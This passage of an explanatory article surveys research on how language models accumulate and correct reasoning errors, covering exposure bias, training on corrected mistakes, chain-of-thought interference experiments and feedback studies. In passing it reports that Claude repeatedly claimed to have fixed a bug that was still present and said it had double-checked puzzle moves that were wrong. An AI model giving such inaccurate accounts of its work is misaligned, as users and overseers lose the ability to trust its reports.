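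Wang and colleagues' remedy is to train the small model on its own mistakes and their corrections. The small model writes a solution step by step, and the larger model estimates how plausible each step is. If a step scores too low, the program goes back to where the score fell most sharply, and the larger model continues from just before that point. The training example contains the small model's faulty steps, a word such as "However", and then the larger model's correction.

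With Qwen3-32B as the larger model, this method gave the small model an average score of 66.6 percent on mathematics tests, compared with 52.8 percent for ordinary imitation. The best competing method, in which the larger model replaces unsuitable steps as soon as they appear, reached 59.4 percent. With GPT-OSS-120B, the new method beat the best competitor by only 2.5 points.

These totals do not isolate what the model gained from seeing its own mistakes, because the method also changed which solutions it learned from. Wang and colleagues tested this more directly by removing the faulty steps from the training examples and keeping the rest of the method. The score on the 2024 AIME fell from 34.2 to 32.1 percent, or about five of 240 attempts, and the score on MATH-500 fell from 85.6 to 83.6 percent, or ten problems. Scores on the 2025 AIME also fell, so the benefit of seeing mistakes is probably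 real, but it accounts for only a small part of the improvement over ordinary imitation.

### What it costs to practise on mistakes

Scheduled sampling is an older remedy, from 2015. During training, the program sometimes replaces a correct token in the prefix with one the model predicted, and does so more often as training goes on. The model is therefore trained on prefixes that contain some of its own output.

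Scheduled sampling puts some of the model's own words into the prefix but leaves the target unchanged. Suppose the training text is "Paris is in France" and the model's first word is "Rome". The model is then trained to continue "Rome" with "is in France". Ferenc Huszár, a machine-learning researcher, showed in 2015 that this can teach a model the wrong probabilities even with unlimited data. The method is also slower than teacher forcing, because the program has to run the model to get its predictions before it can train on them.

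Reinforcement learning avoids the problem of the wrong target because it scores the model's own answer. Researchers proposed it as a fix for exposure bias as early as 2015. Training this way is slow because the model has to write out every answer. It also often provides just one score for thousands of tokens, so if a model makes a mistake, corrects it and gets the right answer, training makes both the mistake and the correction more likely. Reinforcement learning also needs a grader, which is easy to provide for arithmetic but much harder for a story.

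Having a larger model judge every token of the small model's own text gives much more detailed feedback. When Wang and colleagues tested this on a model with 1.7 billion parameters, one such method scored 32.9 percent on the 2024 AIME and 79.2 percent on MATH-500, compared with 18.8 and 69.0 percent for ordinary imitation. Their own method did about equally well. But judging every token takes a lot of memory and requires both models to use the same vocabulary. It also requires a better model, which the developer of the best model does not have.

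Reducing exposure bias also does not guarantee a better model. Tianxing He and colleagues tested ScratchGAN, which is trained without teacher forcing and instead learns by trying to produce text that a second network cannot tell from real text. It did slightly better when continuing its own output than when continuing real text, the reverse of exposure bias. But its developers acknowledged that it generated worse text than a model trained with teacher forcing.

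### Is the training text really free of mistakes?

A model sees some incorrect text in pretraining. Teacher forcing ensures only that the prefix matches the original document, which may contain a student's failed attempt at a proof, a forum post with a wrong answer and a reply pointing out the error, or a program followed by a list of its faults. A model that learns to predict such text has to learn something about how people spot and fix mistakes.

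The online post *Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"* argues that a model would learn to correct small deviations as they arose if its training data contained many examples of a model making mistakes and then being corrected. On this view, errors would compound because the data lacks such examples, not because the model writes one token at a time. The post also considers the objection that such a dataset would have to be many times larger than the internet and is unlikely ever to exist.

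That objection now looks too pessimistic, because at least two methods don't require people to write corrections for the whole of physics. Wang and colleagues generated mistakes and corrections automatically, using at most about 10,000 questions per dataset in their experiments. Reinforcement learning creates new examples of a model's own output during training.

Still, corrections in human writing are an imperfect substitute for training on the model's own mistakes. Writers usually fix their mistakes before publishing, so the published text rarely shows how they did it. The mistakes that remain are also ones that people make. Few people would leave a piece out of a diagram of a sliding puzzle and carry on, so the training data contains little text that shows how to recover from that error.

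These experiments give no evidence of a fault in the transformer's design. Some Qwen3 models self-conditioned and others didn't, but all of them have the same kind of layers, with no path from later layers to earlier ones. Adding such a path would not remove exposure bias if the model still trained only on correct prefixes. When Zou and colleagues fed vectors back into a model, errors accumulated until the team trained it on vectors it had produced itself.

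### Relying on its own text too much, or too little

Exposure bias cannot explain a model's first mistake, because everything the model has written up to that point is correct. When a chat assistant immediately advises someone to walk to the car wash, it has made no earlier error that could have misled it. Exposure bias also doesn't explain why o1-mini subtracted the small kiwis, though it could help explain why the model didn't add them back in a later step.

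This explanation fits some other cases better. In the split conversations that Laban and colleagues tested, a model that had answered too early often failed to recover even after the user restated the whole task. Claude also repeatedly reported that it had fixed a bug that was still there, which might be because it had rarely had to find faults in its own programs.

But a model's overreliance on its own text does not explain the contradictions that seem most foreign to human reasoning. An overreliant model should stick to what it has written, even when that is wrong. Gemini's incompatible replies in the guessing game and Claude's seventh move in the sliding puzzle both contradicted what the model had already written, so these models relied on their earlier text too little. Self-conditioning is a better explanation, since one mistake can make another more likely, but it does not explain the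 first contradiction in an otherwise correct solution.

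## Can models notice and correct their own errors while reasoning?

Every mistake in a chain of thought becomes input to later steps, which can correct it. Whether the process is self-stabilising depends on how often later steps find mistakes and how often they damage correct work. In early research, models did poorly at both finding mistakes and leaving correct work alone.

### When checking made answers worse

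In 2023, the AI researcher Jie Huang and colleagues asked language models to correct their own reasoning without any outside hint. The models often changed right answers to wrong ones.

Suppose a model gets a share a of its answers right at first. When it reviews them, it changes a right answer to a wrong one with probability f, and a wrong answer to a right one with probability g. Its accuracy after the review is

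a(1 − f) + (1 − a)g,

which is an improvement only if (1 − a)g is greater than af. A model that starts at 80 percent, spoils 10 percent of its right answers and repairs 30 percent of its wrong ones ends up at 78 percent. It repairs errors three times as readily as it creates them and still loses accuracy, because it has four times as many right answers to spoil. At 95 percent, g would have to be more than 19 times f. The better a model already is, the more discriminating its reviews have to be.

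In 2024, Gladys Tyen and colleagues reported that models could repair a faulty solution when told where it went wrong, but struggled to find the first wrong step themselves. Their test, BIG-Bench Mistake, contains worked solutions to five kinds of problem. Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) gave the test to newer models in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* The table shows how often four models correctly located the first wrong step, in percent.

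| Type of problem | GPT-4 | Qwen3-30B Instruct | Qwen3-30B Thinking | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching brackets | 17.1 | 15.2 | 38.1 | 88.7 |
| Logical deduction | 40.7 | 57.2 | 76.8 | 82.7 |
| Arithmetic in several steps | 44.0 | 76.0 | 76.4 | 91.0 |
| Tracking shuffled objects | 62.3 | 82.9 | 83.8 | 92.0 |
| Sorting words | 35.0 | 2.8 | 50.8 | 64.3 |

GPT-4's prompts included solved examples and the reasoning models' prompts did not, so the comparison probably understates the progress. The two Qwen models are the same size, but only the Thinking version is a reasoning model. It was much better than the other at brackets and sorting but hardly better at arithmetic or tracking objects, so reasoning training is unlikely to explain all of the improvement since GPT-4.

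o3 could find the first mistake in 92 percent of the solutions about shuffled objects, a task that resembles the sliding puzzle. But the test announces that it is about mistakes. In ordinary reasoning, the model has to start looking without being asked.

### How people catch a slip

People often notice a slip before anyone points it out. In the early 1990s, researchers recording electrical activity from the scalp found a distinctive negative voltage within about a tenth of a second after a wrong button press. They called it the error-related negativity. It appears when people respond too fast in a task they know how to do, and they often slow down on the next attempt. The signal helps much less when someone believes the wrong answer, as with the people who repeated and defended their mistakes about the soup.

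The reader of Sotala's post who tried the sliding puzzle in text alone left a record of this kind of monitoring. The reader tried to move Star up but saw at once that Leaf was in the way, later drew the board with a piece missing and redrew it, and at another point confused the current board with the target. The reader made at least five such slips, noticed them all, and reached a legal 15-move solution. The reader remarked that people would normally erase such mistakes without mentioning them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made similar slips in the same puzzle, but its final answer still contained them.

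### Seven ways to disturb a chain of thought

Von Recum and colleagues tested whether reasoning models recover from errors by altering the models' chains of thought. They gave nine open-weight models, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, 600 problems from mathematics competitions, 231 from science and 326 from logic. Every model had already solved all of these problems. The researchers cut each chain at a point between 10 and 90 percent of its length, altered it there and had the model continue from the altered text eight times. A model passed if at least five of the eight continuations reached the right answer.

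One of the problems asks for a two-digit number N. Putting a 5 in front of N gives 12 less than nine times N, so 500 + N = 9N − 12 and N = 64. In one run, the researchers inserted a false rule about multiplying two-digit numbers by 9 into the model's reasoning. The model wrote "Wait, no, that's not quite right" and went back to the problem statement. In another run, they replaced a step with an encyclopedia passage about slavery and the American constitution, and the model remarked that its problem was about a two-digit number.

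Such recoveries were typical, with most models solving nearly all the problems whatever the interference. Larger models did better, and early interference did more harm than late interference. The researchers also inserted up to five wrong steps into the logic solutions, letting the model write a paragraph of its own reasoning between them. QwQ-32B answered 99.8 percent of the problems correctly after one wrong step and 99.1 percent after five. The smallest model's accuracy fell from 63.4 to 45.6 percent.

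Recovery depended mainly on which model continued the chain. QwQ-32B solved 97 percent of the problems when it continued altered chains that the smallest model had begun. The smallest model solved 65 percent when it continued its own altered chains and 67 percent when it continued QwQ-32B's, so starting from the stronger model's work helped it little.

The table lists all seven kinds of interference. The second column gives the change in chain length for the median model, excluding the inserted text. The last column gives the percentage-point gain in problems passed when the researchers added "Wait" after interfering early in the logic solutions.

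| Interference | Change in length (%) | Gain from "Wait" |
|---|---|---|
| A correct step by another model | +6 | 0.6 |
| Paraphrase of the whole chain so far | −37 | 3.0 |
| Random characters | +18 | 2.2 |
| Encyclopedia passage | +158 | 3.2 |
| Wrong step | +16 | 0.9 |
| Invented mathematical fact | +20 | 1.1 |
| Start of reasoning on another topic | +35 | 20.5 |

After an encyclopedia passage, the chains grew by more than 200 percent on average, in large part because two models' chains grew by more than 600 percent. The other seven models' chains grew by 53 to 167 percent. One of the two, Phi-4-reasoning-plus, also wrote about five times as much as before when the inserted step was correct, so most of its extra text had little to do with repairing errors. The median model wrote only 16 percent more text to deal with a wrong step.

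### What "Wait" does

Models often wrote something like "Wait" or "let me check" just after the interference. Von Recum and colleagues had another model label whether each of the next 20 sentences expressed doubt about the earlier reasoning. In undisturbed chains, about 15 percent of sentences did. The share rose sharply after most kinds of interference and returned to normal within about five sentences. The share was slightly higher in chains that ended in the right answer.

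They conclude that doubt is important to how the models recover. The experiment with "Wait" supports this mainly for changes of topic, where the word helped a model return to its problem. After a wrong step or an invented fact, adding "Wait" gained only about one point. Most models already recovered from those, so there was little room to improve, but the result gives no sign that the word itself helps a model find a mistake.

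Paraphrasing did the most consistent harm, although it was supposed to leave the reasoning unchanged. Another model reworded everything up to the cut, which removed many of the hesitations. Only about 7 percent of the reworded sentences expressed doubt, and the reasoning model continued in the same confident style, expressing doubt in about 8 percent of its own sentences. The new wording apparently made the models check less. Seven of the nine finished sooner than before, and accuracy fell.

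Two details weaken that explanation. The paraphrase replaced the whole chain so far, while every other kind of interference changed or added only one step. GPT-5.1 also compared samples of the paraphrases with the originals and judged that 2 to 8 percent of them, depending on the subject, did not contain equivalent reasoning. Some of the harm may therefore come from lost content. The effect was also modest, since the models still solved most of the problems with paraphrased chains.

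### Recovering from someone else's mistake

These results show that a chain of thought can correct errors, which counts strongly against the idea that one wrong token makes everything after it wrong. They are weaker evidence that models notice their own errors. Every model had already solved every problem, so after a disturbance it could work out the answer again by a route it was likely to get right. Also, a different model, Qwen2.5-32B, wrote the misleading steps. A model's own mistakes are ones it rated as probable when it made them, and it may still rate them as probable when it rechecks them.

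Models that correct an error in a user's message often fail to correct the same error in their own output. Ken Tsui called this the "self-correction blind spot" in 2025.

Some of the inserted steps may not have been wrong. For the two-digit problem, von Recum and colleagues print an example stating that the new number is 500 plus the original, and that this is 12 less than nine times the original. Both statements are true, and the second just repeats the problem. A language model wrote these steps after being told to make them plausible but false. If many of them were true, the recovery rates for wrong steps are too high. The invented facts and the encyclopedia passages do not have this weakness, and models recovered from those too.

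### Natural wrong turns

Researchers can also study errors that models make on their own. Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning*, measured how a model's chance of success changes as it writes. They cut a chain of thought at many points, had the model finish it 128 times from each point, and counted the right answers. If 96 of the 128 continuations from just before a step reach the right answer, and 32 of the 128 from just after it do, that step has lowered the chance of success from 75 to 25 percent.

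They applied this to chains that ended in the right answer, using 2024 AIME problems that the model solved only some of the time. Between 5 and 41 percent of these chains contained a sharp drop, depending on the model. The figure was 18 percent for Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, and 41 percent for the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B. In each of these chains, the model recovered from an error that usually led to failure.

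This is better evidence of natural recovery than the interference experiments, but the count left out chains that ended in a wrong answer, so we don't know what share of wrong turns a model recovers from. Some of the successes were also lucky. In 20 percent of the successful chains from the smallest Qwen2.5 model, the chance of success stayed low until almost the end, a pattern Bachmann and colleagues connect with guessing. They did not find it in Qwen3-32B.

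Bachmann and colleagues link the drops in reasoning models partly to overthinking, in which a model finds the right answer, then abandons it for a flawed one. Huang and colleagues saw the same error in 2023, but here it happens in the middle of a chain of reasoning. Too much search can also lower accuracy. In *Limited Reasoning Space*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested seven models, up to o1-mini, on olympiad-level mathematics. Voting among more solutions, or searching more deeply through possible steps, raised accuracy at first and later lowered it.

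A mistake near the end of an answer seems harder to correct. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *I May Not Have Articulated Myself Clearly*, scored each token by how uncertain the model was about it and how abruptly its predictions had changed from the previous token, then noted where the score peaked. They tested a Llama model with 1 billion parameters on 100 school arithmetic problems. In 57 answers the score peaked in the first quarter of the answer, and 46 percent of those answers were right. In 14 it peaked in the second half, and only two of those were right. The sample is tiny and the model weak, and a late peak could be a symptom of a hard problem rather than a cause of failure.

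Chen and colleagues also describe failures that this score cannot detect, in which the model gives a wrong answer without wavering. On a test of logical reasoning where most failures were of this kind, unsettled answers tended to be right slightly more often than settled ones. The advice to walk to the car wash may be another such failure. A correction mechanism that depends on doubt will not be triggered if nothing in the model's predictions marks the answer as doubtful.

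### Recovering by forgetting

A process can also appear stable because it no longer contains the disturbance. In *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops*, Kaplanski (2026) had GPT-4o mini continue its own text for 30 rounds and inserted outside text partway through. Kaplanski then grouped the texts by similarity and recorded whether the insertion permanently moved a run out of its original group.

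When the software kept only the latest 12,000 characters, a 400-token insertion did this in about 36 percent of runs. When it kept everything, a 400-token insertion did this in about 50 percent of runs, and a 1,500-token insertion did in 75 to 80 percent. Much of the apparent stability in the first setting came from the software deleting the inserted text. The experiment measured what the text was like, not whether it was correct. Even without an insertion, two runs from the same starting point ended in different groups 35 percent of the time.

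The same may be true of the Qwen3 reasoning models that did not self-condition in the running-total test. The interference experiments are more informative because the inserted text stayed in the chain while the model recovered.

### When someone points out the mistake

If finding errors is the main obstacle, a model should do very well once it is told what is wrong. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this under nearly ideal conditions in *Feedback Friction*. After each wrong answer, GPT-4.1 mini compared the attempt with the correct answer, and with a full solution where possible, then explained which step was wrong without revealing the answer. The tested model could then try again, up to ten attempts in total, with every earlier attempt and explanation in its context.

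With the explanations, Llama 4 Maverick solved 22 of 30 AIME problems, compared with 14 when it learned only that its answer was wrong. Most of the improvement came in the first two to four attempts. Even the best models fell short of the score they would have reached by making full use of the feedback, by 15 to 25 percent on the AIME and 3 to 8 percent on GPQA, a set of hard science questions. The strongest model tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking, had started at about 50 percent on the AIME.

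Jiang and colleagues examined the problems that remained unsolved and attributed most of them to the model's failure to use clear and accurate feedback. Some of these failures may reflect a lack of skill. In one task, the models had to multiply five-digit numbers by the rules of base 16, and none got more than 20 percent right after ten attempts. A model could accept a correction and then make a mistake elsewhere in the long calculation.

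On a multiple-choice question with four options, a solver that crosses off each rejected answer is right by the fourth attempt at the latest. The models often kept returning to the same one or two options after feedback had ruled them out, so lack of skill cannot explain their failures. Jiang and colleagues found no evidence that overconfidence or how familiar the subject was explained the problem. Making the output more random and forbidding answers the model had already tried both helped, but the models still fell short of what elimination would achieve. Self-conditioning may contribute, since every rejected answer stays in the context.

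Newer work suggests large models can find many faults without help. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) compares revisions models made with and without seeing a user's complaint. On 1,000 natural examples, a large model fixed the problem 70 percent of the time without seeing the complaint and 89 percent after seeing it. For a small model, the rates were 26 and 53 percent.

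The small model gained more points from feedback, but it also had more left to fix. If feedback never spoiled a repair that the model would have made anyway, it helped the large model fix 19 of the remaining 30 percentage points, or nearly two-thirds, and the small model 27 of the remaining 74, or just over a third. So the large model was better at both finding faults by itself and using a description of the ones it had missed. Even after reading the complaints, it left about one in nine unresolved.

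### Can training supply the missing feedback?

In the post, Sotala was originally about 70 percent confident that reasoning models would not change the overall picture. Sotala argued that a longer chain of thought does not help a model that is heading in the wrong direction, and that if the model cannot recognise errors in general, more steps just give it more chances to make errors it won't catch.

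A commenter on *Surprising LLM reasoning failures make me think we still need qualitative breakthroughs* compared the failures to optical illusions. People know the common visual illusions and have learned to distrust their eyes in those cases. The models' illusions are in text and unfamiliar to people, so they look baffling. The commenter argued that a model needs some kind of feedback in training to work around its illusions, and that, at the time, only training on long reasoning plausibly offered it.

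Sotala objected that an illusion is an odd exception, whereas these failures seemed central to how the models reason. The commenter replied that people have had evolution and a lifetime of feedback to limit the damage from their illusions. A system without such feedback would suffer far more from the same sort of weakness, so the severity of the failures does not show that they are different in kind.

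This claim is about learning from consequences and does not require layer feedback. It also implies that models should improve more at some tasks than others. Sotala pointed out that reasoning models did best in mathematics, programming and logic, where a program can generate problems and grade the answers. Turning on Claude's extended thinking had made no clear difference to its fiction. On this view, models would eventually master sliding puzzles but continue to lose track of details in stories, such as which character had left a jacket in the closet.

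Sotala then argued the opposite case, considering how reasoning training could help outside those areas. A model could learn to check whether anything it had written was unrealistic or contradicted something established earlier. For a long text, several copies could check different parts at once. Claude had often recognised a mistake as soon as Sotala mentioned it, so it only needed a habit of checking. After this argument, Sotala's confidence that reasoning models would not change the situation fell from 70 percent to at most 30 percent.

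The commenter's test was whether the failures would survive late 2025, or perhaps early 2026, as developers trained models on much longer reasoning. The failures have become much rarer, though even the best model on Humanity's First Exam still makes some errors of this kind. Error-finding scores have also risen a lot since GPT-4. These changes fit the commenter's prediction, but developers changed many other things over the same period, including model size and the rest of the training data.

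Reasoning training is also no longer the only candidate for how models learn to correct their errors, since Wang and colleagues trained models on mistakes and their corrections. But there is still little evidence about long stories or everyday advice, where no program can grade the result and where Sotala's original doubts were strongest.

### Keeping the reasoning

A model can correct its earlier reasoning only if that reasoning is still available to it. When a model works in many short turns, as in the Hangman games, the surrounding software determines what it sees. This can matter a lot for a very capable model, as results on ARC-AGI-3, a collection of puzzle games with undisclosed rules, show.

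ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results with two kinds of software. The standard version lets the model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The other uses OpenAI's own method, which keeps the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations. The best scores were 62.7 percent with the standard version, at maximum reasoning effort, and 99.9 percent with OpenAI's method, at a lower setting. ARC Prize also tested both versions at equal effort.

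| Reasoning effort | Notes only (%) | OpenAI's method (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 |

The difference in effort therefore did not cause the gap. With OpenAI's method, effort hardly affected the score. With notes, the model did far better at maximum effort than at low effort, perhaps because it had to reconstruct what it had already worked out. On the games it solved both ways, it used about half as many tokens with OpenAI's method as with notes.

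In the bottom row, the score rose from 35.2 to 96.7 percent with reasoning set to "none". If that setting turns the hidden reasoning off, there was hardly any reasoning to preserve, so much of the gain probably came from keeping more of the conversation, including what the model had tried and what happened next. The results do not separate this effect from that of preserving the reasoning, or show how many errors the model corrected.

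Both versions used the same network, and the game responded to every move. They differed in how much of its own past the model could consult when a response arrived. A player that remembers expecting a door to open can learn something when it stays shut. With only a few notes, the model may no longer have that expectation to compare with the result. A more complete token loop therefore removed nearly all the failures without any change to the layers.

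### What outside checks add

A model that reviews its own work uses the same network that made the mistake. If a learned association led it to subtract the small kiwis, the same association is likely to make the subtraction look right. An outside check is valuable because any errors it makes have other causes.

A program to check solutions to the sliding puzzle would need only a few lines of code. For each move, it would look up where the piece is and check whether the next square is adjacent and empty. It would have rejected Claude's seventh move because Flower was in the way. In the earlier formula, f is zero for a correct checking program because it never rejects a legal solution, so a review can only help, however good the model was to begin with.

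Such a check also makes repeated attempts useful, as a proof checker does in mathematics, but only if the attempts differ. The models that Jiang and colleagues tested received reliable feedback and still returned to answers that the feedback had ruled out.

Writing a search program, as Claude did after Sotala asked about methods, goes further than checking. The program keeps track of the pieces, so the model's weakness at this no longer matters. But using a program does not make the model better at explaining the answer. Another commenter found that o4-mini-high gave the correct minimum of 15 moves but, when asked for a proof, cited the result of a search and did not give the simpler proof from the distances between the pieces and their targets.

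GPT-6 Astra built its own checks when ARC Prize let it run code during the games. In a maze with guards and moving patrols, it first wrote a program to find routes, then added others to handle combat and predict the patrols' movements. Another program compared its predictions with what happened in the game. Claude lacked something like this when it reported that it had double-checked its moves. The comparison could show that a prediction was wrong, whatever the model expected.

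These checks cover only what someone has thought to specify. A program that tests whether moves are legal won't detect that a solution is longer than necessary. The model couldn't write a check that catches the advice to walk to the car wash without first inferring that the car needs to be there.
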